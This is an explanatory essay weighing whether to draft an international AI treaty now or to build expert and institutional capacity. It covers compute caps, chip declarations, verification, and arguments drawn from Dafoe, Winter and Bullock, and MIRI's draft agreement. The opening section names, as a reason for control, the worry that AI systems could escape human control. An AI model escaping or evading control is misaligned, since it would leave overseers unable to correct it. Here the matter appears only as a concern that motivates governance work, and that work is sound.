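# International control of advanced AI: whether to plan it in advance or to prepare the people and institutions who would negotiate it

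## What international control of AI would mean and why its timing is disputed

International control of artificial intelligence means binding limits that states accept on developing or using the most capable AI systems, with verification and agreed responses to violations. Supporters worry that AI systems could escape human control, that AI could help people carry out biological attacks and cyberattacks, and that governments could race each other without checking whether their systems are safe. The usual comparison is with the control of nuclear weapons, but nothing similar exists yet for advanced AI. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the London think tank Chatham House, found that most existing efforts go no further than transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint.

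Even people who take international control of AI seriously disagree about what to do before governments are ready to negotiate. Some want a blueprint for an international agreement, detailed enough to specify its limits, institutions and inspection methods. Others would use the time to prepare the people and organisations that will one day negotiate it.

### What counts as international control

A government can restrict AI developers on its own territory, but its law binds nobody abroad and gives foreign governments no right to inspect those developers. National limits matter less when several developers are close to the frontier. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, guess that a pause by the United States alone would last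 about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concede that domestic regulation could be enough to govern the frontier, at least for a time, if a single country held a secure lead through export controls on chips and strong protection of its models against theft.

Voluntary company commitments are even weaker. A company can withdraw a promise to test its models or to stop at some danger sign, and a rival government has no way to enforce that promise.

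Information exchange is the kind of cooperation people most easily mistake for control. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes a US-China dialogue that year in which the two governments expect to share testing practices and alert each other to serious incidents, but neither gives up anything it wants to build. Nor do governments give up anything in track-two dialogue, in which experts from rival countries talk unofficially without committing their governments. Such contacts can still lead to control, because a staged agreement begins with modest steps like these and adds stricter ones as trust and verification improve.

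### Training compute and control points

Any limit on a dangerous technology requires a control point, which is an input or step that the technology needs and that governments can watch or restrict. Uranium is the obvious control point for nuclear weapons. Most proposals for AI focus on chips because of how developers make models.

During training, a computer program works through huge amounts of data and adjusts billions of internal numbers, the model's weights, until its output improves. Every adjustment costs arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of calculations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single sums or multiplications. To a first approximation:

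training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds of training

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform at most roughly 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A thousand chips would finish in a month, while sixteen would need five years. For comparison, Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

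A frontier developer needs thousands of chips, which are expensive, specialised and made through a narrow supply chain. Data and algorithms are much harder to control because anyone can copy them over a network. The data centres that house the chips draw a lot of power and are hard to hide entirely, but Scher and Thiergart would still track chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centres. Their main reason is that developers can use distributed training to split one run across several sites, so that many modest data centres act as one large one.

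Compute is only a proxy for danger, and it becomes less accurate as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. If that trend held for four years, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10^22, and the sixteen chips that needed five years would need about three weeks. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, by itself reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven. Developers also now get better results by using more compute at inference, the stage when a finished model answers, which a cap on training does not limit. States that rely on a cap would therefore have to lower it repeatedly or also restrict research, which is far more intrusive to police.

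### The parts of an agreement

If two rival states agreed to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues, they would still have to settle nearly everything else.

A and B first have to decide whether the cap covers military laboratories as well as private firms, and whether it covers firms from A that rent data centres in a third country. In this example, it covers all new training by anyone under either state's jurisdiction but not the use of existing models. Besides the figure for the cap, they need a procedure for revising it and a rule that adds together successive training runs of the same model. Without that rule, a laboratory could train a model to just under the cap and then train it further.

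Each state then makes a declaration listing its AI chips, their owners and their locations. B declares 20,000 H100s in three data centres. A wants to know whether the list is complete and whether the chips are doing what B claims. The methods that parties to an agreement use to check that the others are keeping it are called verification. To check the list, inspectors can count the chips, install cameras so that none leave unnoticed, and compare the total with factory records.

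How the chips are used is harder to check. A forbidden run needs about 700,000 chip-hours, which about eighty chips can supply in a year. B therefore has to account for all but eighty of its 20,000 chips, all year round. Scher and Thiergart describe several ways to get closer to this. Inspectors could re-run samples of B's declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, or engineers could throttle the connections between groups of chips, leaving enough capacity to send answers to users but too little to train a large model jointly. Most of the methods they review still need years of research, though they think physical access to the buildings can often substitute for the missing technology. However, Wilkinson and colleagues judge that China cannot accept outsiders examining confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States sees no reason to bind its own industry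 by treaty.

If the cameras in one of B's halls go dark for a week and the agreement has no prescribed response, A can only ignore the incident or walk out. A and B might instead agree on a sequence in advance: an explanation within days, then an inspection at short notice, then sanctions such as a halt to chip exports. If those fail, Scher and colleagues would let states disrupt the offending project. The early steps matter more than this last one because most incidents would probably raise suspicion without proving a violation, as the camera outage does.

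Finally, A and B need conditions for ending the cap. They could give it a fixed term, or tie its end to progress on the danger that led to it, such as several years in which researchers reliably made AI systems pursue the goals their makers intended. Withdrawal is delicate because the chips stay where they are. If B withdrew and used all 20,000 for the forbidden run, it would finish in about a day and a half.

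### The Collingridge dilemma

States would have to decide when to attempt such control. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic account of why this kind of timing is difficult. While a technology is young, society can still change it easily but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

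Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could easily have altered its design and use, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Decades later these problems were obvious, but so much else depended on the car that changing it meant changing many other things too. Collingridge called this entrenchment.

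*Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the literature, divides what is not yet known about advanced AI into technical questions (what form the systems will take, and when), questions about who will build and deploy them, and questions about which government measures will be workable when they arrive. Anyone who drafts an agreement early has to guess at all of these. Waiting also has drawbacks, because chips spread to more places in the meantime. Scher and colleagues add that once a model exists that can do catastrophic harm simply by running, states must control its use as well as the training of new ones.

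Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, where people discover a mistake quickly and can undo it cheaply. Croy objects that this still requires prediction, because correctability costs money and nobody can tell how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. He thinks knowledge arrives gradually, so regulators are seldom wholly ignorant or wholly too late. This seems right for AI, and it shifts the argument to how much anyone can know at a given date. A cap that is too low is also easier to correct than one that is too high. If A and B set theirs too low, they lose some benefits but can raise it next year, whereas setting it too high may let through a model whose copies nobody can recall.

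An arms race between states worsens early ignorance of AI's harms. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, warns that developers who think the winner will take everything have a strong incentive to cut corners on safety. The tests they skip would have revealed the harms. Rivals also keep their results secret. Shen (2026), in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma’s Policy Dimension*, adds that international law hardly restricts how a state defines a security risk, so governments tend to assess risks with their competitive position in mind, and that the resulting export controls and investment screening distort what regulators in different countries can learn from each other.

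The race also worsens entrenchment. In Collingridge's account, as Genus and Stirling present it, competition narrows the options under consideration and makes influential people less critical, so they perfect one path instead of asking whether to take it. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* notes that states already fear regulating AI too much more than they fear regulating it too little. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that if B will race whatever A does, A would remove little of the danger by stopping and would almost certainly lose, so A races even when it thinks catastrophe is likely. This argument depends on A believing that its own effort adds little to the risk, which a leader might well doubt. The argument is also much weaker if A can see that B has stopped, which is a large part of why so much of the literature is about verification.

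A policy window is a short period, often after a shock, in which governments will consider measures they would otherwise reject. Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, after which states agreed on nuclear safety norms that experts had long wanted. If such a window opens for AI, negotiators will have to work with whatever has been prepared by then.

### Competence, capacity and credibility

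Dafoe, a political scientist, named three things to prepare. One is competence, the knowledge and judgement of the people who would design, negotiate or run an agreement. A competent negotiator for A would know that better algorithms make a fixed cap less effective over time, and would refuse to sign without a clause for lowering it.

Capacity is the staff, institutions, legal powers and technical tools available when a decision has to be made. One such tool is a tamper-proof processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks that the chip's work matches what the owner declared. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. If A and B begin that work only when the crisis begins, their inspectors will have to work without these processors for the first two years.

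Credibility is the trust that decision makers and the public place in an expert or body, and it includes access to the decision makers. Suppose A's intelligence service reports that power use at one of B's sites has jumped. Power readings are poor evidence of what chips are doing. An adviser who understands this could prevent a needless rupture, but only if A's president already trusts her and lets her into the meeting.

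The main positions differ on how much of the advance work should go into these three and how much into texts. Dafoe thinks a plan written many years ahead is almost guaranteed to fail, so most of the effort should go into people and institutions that can write a good one when the time comes. Scher and colleagues think leaders will need prepared measures as soon as they decide to act, so somebody must draft the agreement now. According to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), traditional arms control is ill-suited to AI of human-level generality, so states should look for other forms of governance instead of aiming at nuclear-style control.

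## The case for preparing people and institutions instead of plans

Dafoe made the case against early blueprints in a few paragraphs of a longer essay, published in September 2020, on what research into AI governance is for. He counts international control among the most important problems in the field, so his quarrel is only with trying to write the solution down many years ahead. In numbered steps, the argument is:

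1. Which plan would work depends on many facts about the situation. They include how strong governments are and what part they play in AI, what danger the research poses and how people perceive it, which control points exist, where the technology is heading, and the state of geopolitics.
2. Nobody can know most of these facts many years ahead.
3. A plan that assumes the wrong facts will fail.
4. People who try to write a plan learn things that stay useful when the facts turn out differently.
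5. Early effort should therefore go mostly into people who can write a good plan when the time comes, and into getting them a hearing.

He supports this with the failed attempt to control nuclear weapons in 1945 and 1946. He thinks the outcome depended on details of diplomacy and personality that no earlier planner could have known.

Dafoe doubts prediction partly because he takes several possible forms of powerful AI seriously. It might arrive as a single system far beyond human ability, as many AI systems and services, or as a general-purpose technology like electricity that shifts wages, surveillance and military power without any one dangerous machine. Someone who is convinced of the first and expects it soon faces far fewer unknowns, and Dafoe accepts that such a person should concentrate on the groups most likely to build the system. Some of the dispute about blueprints is therefore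 a dispute about how AI will develop. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty to prevent superintelligence, so they had settled what the danger was before they started.

### How many situations a plan has to fit

A made-up example shows why the number of unknowns matters. Suppose that eight factors decide which agreement would work, and that each can take three values:

| Factor | Possible values |
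|---|---|
| Who builds the leading systems | companies, governments, both together |
| Main danger | misuse, accident, war |
| What leaders think of the danger | they dismiss it, dispute it, accept it |
| Best control point | chips, electricity, neither |
| Pace of progress | slow, steady, sudden |
| States at the frontier | one, two, several |
| Relations between them | hostile, wary, friendly |
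| Verification tools | none, partial, reliable |

Eight factors with three possible values each allow 3^8 = 6,561 combinations, so a plan that works in only one of them is very unlikely to be the right one. An expert who wants to prepare for all of them has only 3 × 8 = 24 values to study, such as what hostile relations do to inspections or what a sudden jump in capability does to a cap on training. Once she knows which eight values apply, she can combine what she has learned about each.

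The comparison overstates the case for Dafoe's side, though, because real factors are correlated. If governments build the leading systems, for instance, military danger and hostile relations both become more likely. If the eight factors formed four pairs, and one member of each pair always determined the other, only 3^4 = 81 combinations would remain.

A plan can also suit many situations. An agreement that works for any values of five of the factors, and for two of the three values of each of the other three, would fit 1,944 of the 6,561 combinations, or about 30 percent. A rule for counting chips might apply this broadly, since it is useful whether the chips belong to companies or to armies. Drafters can also write alternative clauses for different cases.

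The expert needs to know more than the 24 individual values, because the factors affect each other. For example, hostile relations matter much more when verification tools are poor. Eight factors with three values each give 252 pairs of values from different factors, which is a lot to learn but far fewer than the 6,561 combinations of all eight.

The argument also weakens as the crisis approaches, because each factor becomes easier to guess. If a drafter has an 80 percent chance of guessing each factor correctly, and the guesses are independent, she gets all eight right about 17 percent of the time. With a 95 percent chance on each, that rises to about 66 percent. Dafoe's prediction therefore depends heavily on the words "many years in advance", and someone who agrees with him about 2020 could reasonably favour a draft written a year before negotiations.

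### Rules that stopped working

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), have collected cases of rules that failed because their drafters assumed the wrong facts. In *The Governance Misspecification Problem* (2024), they explain that lawmakers who cannot write their real purpose into a rule often regulate a proxy, something easy to define or measure. The rule fails when regulating the proxy doesn't serve the purpose.

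The US Congress made this mistake in 1992, when it expected digital tape recorders to become a standard household appliance. The Audio Home Recording Act required royalties on equipment for copying digital music, but its definition of a digital recording left out anything stored on a computer hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court found that the law did not cover the player. The Act had become obsolete in less than six years. Nevada made the opposite mistake in 2011. Its law on driverless cars defined them so broadly that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it.

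The closest precedent for a cap on AI training is American export controls on supercomputers. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. It raised the threshold six times, to 85 billion in 2000, doubling it roughly once a year. By the late 1990s anyone could link cheap computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, so the threshold no longer meant much, but the government kept the measure until 2006. Lowering a cap on AI training is probably harder politically than raising an export threshold, because each revision bans training that was previously legal.

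Winter and Bullock also cite the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so on the accepted reading it was never "in orbit". The missile could evade American early-warning radar. The United States extended its warning system, and in 1979 the Soviet Union agreed to a ban that covered such missiles by name.

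These cases support Dafoe on exact numbers and narrow definitions. They give weaker support to his claim that an early plan is almost guaranteed to fail. The gap in the Outer Space Treaty was serious, but the two governments dealt with it without having to start again. Winter and Bullock give no figure for how often early rules go wrong, so their cases cannot show that failure is nearly certain. Waiting does not solve the problem either. Winter and Bullock also criticise an American law on computer misuse whose main wording dates from 1996, when computers were no longer new. Read literally, the law makes it a crime to check social media at work when company policy forbids it.

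Their remedies are to use fewer proxies, state the purpose in the rule itself, review rules regularly and update them fast. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, the chip company Nvidia sold modified versions there that complied with the rules. A year later the Commerce Department announced a ban on those too, which took effect in less than a week. Treaty drafters can follow most of this advice, but they cannot update a treaty that fast. The Commerce Department was changing its own rule, whereas each change to a treaty needs the agreement of the other side, which may benefit from the loophole.

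### The product model and the field-building model

Dafoe's advice to invest in people rests on a two-stage account of how research does good, which Dafoe calls the asset-decision model. Researchers first produce assets, and later somebody makes an important decision, which goes better if the right assets are available. The decision-maker could be a head of state, a general, a diplomat, a chief executive, an AI researcher or an activist. The assets include technical solutions and strategic insights, but also a shared view of the risks, a more cooperative outlook, and competent advisers with the authority and connections to be heard.

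Suppose a president must decide overnight whether to accept a rival's offer of mutual inspections. An adviser who helped write a ten-year-old report on inspection methods would probably be more useful than the report itself, because she knows which parts are obsolete and can call her counterpart in the other capital.

People who hold what Dafoe calls the product model value research mainly for its written answers to specific questions. He thinks this suits applied work on a well-defined problem, such as a COVID-19 vaccine, where everyone knows beforehand what the finished product is for. He also suspects that researchers keep the model going because those who award grants like a concrete story about results. His alternative is the field-building model, which puts most of the value in five by-products of research:

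- It draws people with other kinds of expertise into AI governance.
- It makes the researchers themselves more competent.
- It gives authority and prestige to people with thoughtful views on long-term risks.
- It enlarges the field, with a wider network, better career paths and more room for junior people.
- It screens and trains junior researchers, gives them credentials and places them in jobs.

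Dafoe estimates that perhaps 80 percent of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than the written product. For AI safety research, he gives the product a larger share, though still less than half. He offers no data for these estimates, and it is hard to see how anyone could collect any, since much of the value depends on decisions that nobody has made yet.

The estimate is also less useful to a funder than it seems because, as Dafoe adds, aiming for good written research may still be the best way to get the by-products. Governments similarly award basic science grants on merit but justify the budget by the trained people and new companies that result. A funder who accepts this might well pay a team to draft a treaty, expecting the team to remain useful after the draft goes out of date. The remaining disagreement with people who favour drafting is over whether it is worth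 paying to keep the text current and to get governments to read it.

In a note to the essay, Dafoe allows that the product model becomes more appropriate as a governance problem becomes clearer, more urgent and more in need of a written solution. The extreme case is drafting the constitution of an important new institution, and even there he thinks the experts' unwritten knowledge is critical. His 2020 advice could therefore stop applying even if it was right at the time. He gives no test for recognising when that has happened, so two people could accept the whole essay and still disagree about whether to start drafting today.

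### Eisenhower's maxim

Dafoe supports his view with a maxim from Dwight Eisenhower: "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable." WIST (2010), a collection of quotations, traces this wording to Richard Nixon's book *Six Crises* (1962), in which Nixon was quoting Eisenhower. According to the Eisenhower Library, Eisenhower himself said "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything" in a speech on 14 November 1957, and he introduced it as something he had heard long ago in the Army.

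Eisenhower gave an older version in a 1950 letter to an American diplomat, where he credited an unnamed "very successful soldier" with the remark that "Peace-time plans are of no particular value, but peace-time planning is indispensable." *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning Is Everything* (2020), a blog's repost of research by the website Quote Investigator, has the text. The word "peace-time" limits the remark to plans that officers write before they know which war is coming, which is close to Dafoe's point. It would be odd to apply it to plans for a battle already in view, since Eisenhower had commanded the Normandy landings.

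The story Eisenhower told in the 1957 speech is less one-sided than the maxim. *Plans are worthless, but planning is everything* (2019), another blog post, recounts that before the First World War, American officers trained with maps of Alsace-Lorraine, a region on the border between France and Germany. Reformers decided that the region had nothing to do with American forces and switched to maps of a place in the United States. A few years later, American soldiers were fighting in Alsace-Lorraine. Eisenhower's moral was that emergencies are by definition unexpected. But the old maps would have been very useful, so one could equally conclude that specific preparation for an unlikely case is sometimes worthwhile, and that the reformers' mistake was to discard it.

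### What Dafoe has done since

Dafoe has since followed his own advice. He left his post as founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI for the AI company Google DeepMind, where he became director of frontier safety and governance. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he had been advising two of DeepMind's founders informally and thought he could do so better from inside, where he would understand the decisions they faced and could reach more of the people who made them. He argued that in pivotal moments a great deal depends on who is in the room and what ideas they bring. He also wanted to strengthen decision makers who were already careful about safety, competent and wise.

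He named several people who had spent time at the centre and gone on to prominent jobs, including Jade Leung, by then chief technology officer of the British government's AI Safety Institute. This is decent evidence that field-building can put people near power, but much weaker evidence that they make better decisions than whoever would otherwise have had the job. We can also learn little from it about international control, since none of them has yet had a binding agreement on advanced AI to negotiate.

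Dafoe's remarks about the room also support his opponents' case. If so much depends on the ideas people bring with them, a finished draft is one way to bring an idea. In the same interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that military and economic competition forces groups to adopt new technologies they might prefer to avoid, and that such systems often resist attempts to change their course. He concludes that people should put their effort where it has leverage. That conclusion fits a focus on rare crises, but his argument about competition also means that a well-advised leader may have few real choices if a rival is close behind.

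### Radical optionality

Dafoe wrote mainly about researchers and the people they advise. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, apply a similar idea to governments. They want democratic governments to avoid heavy regulation of AI for now, and to use the time to become able to regulate it well. In the published essay, dated 20 April 2026, they make four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that somebody will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
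2. What such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, and how best to handle them are all profoundly uncertain.
3. A technology this important to national security will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology exists.

A preview copy of the essay listed a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will likely outweigh its risks. Winter and Bullock were right to leave it out of the published list, because pessimists have as much reason as optimists to want competent regulators. They still lean towards optimism elsewhere in the essay, arguing that new technologies have usually helped society in the long run.

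Winter and Bullock propose ordinary measures, many of them meant to get information to the government. Companies would publish their safety policies and send more sensitive details, such as the results of internal tests, to a federal agency. Auditors would later check that companies follow their own policies. An employee who reported a serious danger would have legal protection even if the company had broken no law. Congress would give a permanent legal basis and more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. The government would set voluntary standards for protecting models from theft, and could make compliance a condition of federal contracts. Agencies would hire faster and pay better, perhaps with a reserve corps of private-sector experts to call in during an emergency. Congress would also avoid sweeping bans on state AI laws until it had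 decided on a federal replacement.

They also want flexible rules, for the reasons given in their earlier work on misspecification. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its highly capable R1. An agency could have changed a threshold like that much faster than a legislature. Another kind of flexible rule takes effect only if a specified event happens, such as a model showing a dangerous ability.

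The proposal is "radical" in how much it would spend. Winter and Bullock think governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping their options open. They argue that the stakes are so high that even a measure with a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing would be worth it. The argument holds if success would be worth more than twenty times what is spent. But the same calculation would justify spending on draft treaties, verification research or nearly anything else that might help. It therefore doesn't help a government decide what to do first, and a government has to decide because good officials and political attention are limited even when money is not.

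Winter and Bullock claim that their measures would put only "negligible burdens" on AI companies. Their evidence is strongest for reporting. A rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies, by their count, to send the Commerce Department one email every few months. The companies suggested changes but did not object to the basic idea. Winter and Bullock concede that audits cost more, and that badly designed reporting or whistleblower rules could do harm.

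The claim is weaker for some of the other measures. The security standards cost little mainly because they are voluntary, and a company that seriously tried to keep out a foreign intelligence service would have to spend a lot. Rules that take effect only after a trigger cost little until then, but not afterward.

### Objections

Dafoe's view is hard to disprove. If governments ignore an early blueprint, that is what he predicted. If they adopt one after experts have rewritten it, he could credit the experts, and if well-prepared experts fail, he could say they needed more preparation. It should still count against him if governments adopt a text written many years earlier with its main provisions intact, or if competent advisers have the leaders' full attention in a crisis but produce nothing usable because they had no draft to start from and no time to write one.

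People who hold this position also benefit from it. If four-fifths of the value of research lies outside the written product, a disappointing report is no reason to stop funding the institute that wrote it, and Dafoe was leading a research centre around the time he made that estimate. Bullock (2026) describes radical optionality as a guiding philosophy for LawAI's own research and consulting. AI companies also have reason to like the position because it requires little of them now, a concern that comes up in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview with Bullock, *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*. These incentives don't make the position false, but they are a reason to ask for better evidence than an estimate by someone in the field. People who draft treaties need grants too, and Dafoe complained that the product model makes researchers who promise concrete results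 look better.

That evidence is difficult to get, because competence is harder to check than a draft treaty, which anyone can read for loopholes. Dafoe says he has learned a great deal about international control but finds it hard to put the lessons in writing, so outsiders have to take much of it on trust. The job titles of former colleagues measure credibility more than competence. A better test would be to give a team two days to write an agreement for an unfamiliar crisis and have experienced negotiators and engineers grade it. People also take unwritten knowledge with them when they change jobs, as Dafoe did when he moved to DeepMind, whereas a written draft would have stayed where others could use it.

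Governments can also misuse new powers. Winter and Bullock discuss the worry that regulators will look for reasons to use the powers they are given, and answer that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. They also leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals because of the danger of abuse. Their example is the dispute between the US Department of War and the AI company Anthropic, in which, in their view, the government appears to have used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime against a domestic company over a contract negotiation. This example weakens their answer, because White House supervision is little help when the executive branch itself is the problem. A reader who replied to Bullock wrote that, since a Supreme Court decision in June 2026, the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, which makes it hard to build an expert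 and independent staff. Most of the measures would still be hard to abuse. Better model testing gives a bad government little extra power over its critics, though detailed reports on what companies are building might give it more.

The biggest problem for international control is that a country can build a capable regulator without reaching an agreement with any other country. The only international measure Winter and Bullock propose is sharing information with close allies, as when British and American government institutes test a model together. Some domestic capacity would carry over to a treaty. Officials who have learned to check an American company's reports would be better at judging whether a Chinese declaration is plausible. But some domestic practices could make a treaty harder to carry out, since a government that has spent years keeping foreigners away from its companies' models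 will find it harder to let foreign inspectors in.

Winter and Bullock think an international ban on frontier AI development has no realistic chance in the near future and would be a bad idea anyway, though they invite people who want one to support their measures in the meantime. They do not claim to be preparing for a treaty, and their measures would leave some of that preparation undone. Hiring engineers for a testing agency does not produce diplomats who know their counterparts in Beijing, or an inspection procedure that both sides have discussed.

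## The case for drafting an agreement now

A government could have skilled engineers, trusted advisers and a well-funded testing agency, and still enter a negotiation with nothing to propose. People who want a draft agreement now fear that governments would therefore miss the chance to reach an agreement after a crisis. They point to how governments behave after a shock, how negotiators write treaties, what people learn by drafting, and how soon dangerous AI systems may arrive.

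### Windows that open and close

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, developed the idea of the policy window in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on a study of health and transport policy in the US federal government. He described three largely independent streams: problems, proposals and politics. Problems gain attention when a disaster happens or a statistic worsens. Specialists work out proposals, often years before any politician wants them. Politics changes with elections and the public mood. A window opens when a problem becomes pressing or the politics shifts, and advocates then have a short time to connect their proposal to the problem. The window can close because officials believe they have dealt with the matter, because the event that opened it drops out of the news, or because nobody had a workable proposal ready.

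The economist Milton Friedman gave his allies similar advice in the 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* (quoted in the 2023 blog post *Milton Friedman on the import of crises*). He wrote that only a real or perceived crisis produces real change, and that "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around." He thought people like him should keep alternatives available until they became politically possible.

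An AI agreement needs at least two governments to be open to it at the same time. Suppose the US and Chinese governments would each consider a cap on AI training in one year out of ten. If those years fell independently, both would be willing in only one year out of a hundred. A shock that frightened both governments would make those years coincide more often, but the overlap could still be short. This makes a finished text more valuable if the moment comes, but also less likely ever to be used.

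Friedman was also talking about ideas, and an idea can be as short as "cap the training runs and count the chips". To justify drafting a full agreement, its advocates have to show that governments could not work out the details after deciding to act. The history of arms control helps their case. Scher and colleagues note that the 1991 START treaty, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, took nine years of intermittent negotiation.

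### What a written text adds

Treaty writers borrow heavily from older treaties. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites and other remote sensors that each used to check on the other. Scher and colleagues found similar language in treaties from 1987, 1996 and 2010, and put it in their own draft AI agreement. This suggests that early wording can influence negotiations for decades. However, governments had already accepted the 1972 wording when later negotiators copied it, and none has accepted any of the AI drafts.

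Drafting also shows what nobody has worked out yet. Scher and colleagues left bracketed notes where they lacked a precise definition of an AI chip, a full list of the equipment for making one, and a procedure for monitoring approved training runs. Each note identifies a research task that a general call for international control would not have revealed.

Rival drafts can expose disagreements too. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes draft treaty text for a joint project, modelled on the international satellite organisation Intelsat, that would have a monopoly on developing AI of human-level generality. Scher and colleagues would stop everyone from advancing towards superintelligence, and mention a joint project only as a later possibility. Supporters of either plan could call it international control of AI, and without the texts they might not notice how little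 they agree on.

Dafoe warned about plans written many years ahead. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for AI that can automate AI research run from 2028 to 2033. If the earliest date is right, a text from late 2025 came only two or three years before the danger, much less time than START took to negotiate. If such AI is still decades away, Dafoe's objection fully applies. The case for drafting now therefore depends on a forecast, but governments need only think an early date likely enough to justify the modest effort of writing a text.

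### Who would join and who would decide

Scher and three colleagues published the most detailed text of an agreement so far in November 2025, as members of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. It has fifteen articles, with notes on the reasoning and on older treaties with similar provisions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls it an example of such an agreement.

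The United States and China would lead a coalition of states. They would be the only initial members of its Executive Council, which would act by consensus. Either could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement from day to day. Scher and colleagues kept the council small so that it could change the rules quickly. They also think an agreement between these two countries alone would last perhaps a couple of years before a third country caught up, so the coalition has to recruit nearly every other country.

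The main incentive to join is access to AI chips, which members could buy and use under supervision. Outsiders could buy neither the chips nor the machines that make them. Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing the agreement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. Abecassis, one of the drafters, compares the coalition to a defensive military alliance between former rivals who face an urgent common threat.

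Other members would have little say. An amendment takes effect once the council agrees on it, so India or France could end up with obligations it never voted for. Either could withdraw, but only by giving up its larger clusters of AI chips. Scher and colleagues would allow other powerful states to join the council and expect them to bargain over joining. But each new member would have a veto, which would slow the council.

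### The limits on training

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore limit training compute:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Anyone may train without approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Developers must report the run beforehand and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
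| Above 10^24 FLOP | States must prohibit it |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10^23 FLOP | States must prohibit it |

The lowest threshold is meant to exempt hobbyists and small laboratories. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach it, so nobody would cross it by accident. Models of that size have so far seemed harmless.

In the middle band, developers would have to show inspectors their code and data, and could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could pause a run that showed worrying results. It would also learn from these runs whether models were becoming more capable at a given size despite the other restrictions.

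The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is less than the compute used to train good models from 2025, including DeepSeek's. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because algorithms would probably improve before any agreement took effect. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which navies scrapped dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a cap below what countries already have.

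The limit is lower for further training of finished models because, by mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Governments cannot recall downloaded copies, but they could stop people from making large improvements to them.

The technical body could also allow exceptions, even above the ceiling, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

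If delay would be dangerous, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold at once. The change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. Scher and colleagues value the consensus rule because it stops short-term pressure from loosening the limits. But the rule lets either country block reductions in the compute cap, which will probably be needed.

### Finding and watching the chips

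Within 120 days, every member would have to find each cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s and move it to a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Members would update their lists every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed.

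The limit of sixteen is a compromise. A lower one would be nearly impossible to enforce, while a higher one would leave more people able to train a forbidden model in secret. Scher and colleagues estimate how long clusters of different sizes would need to reach the ceiling, and how soon governments could register them:

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | When governments could register them |
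|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | never |

These times assume that the chips run at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, which is about twice as fast as the standard format. For all but the largest clusters, governments could find the chips at about the time their owners could finish a forbidden run.

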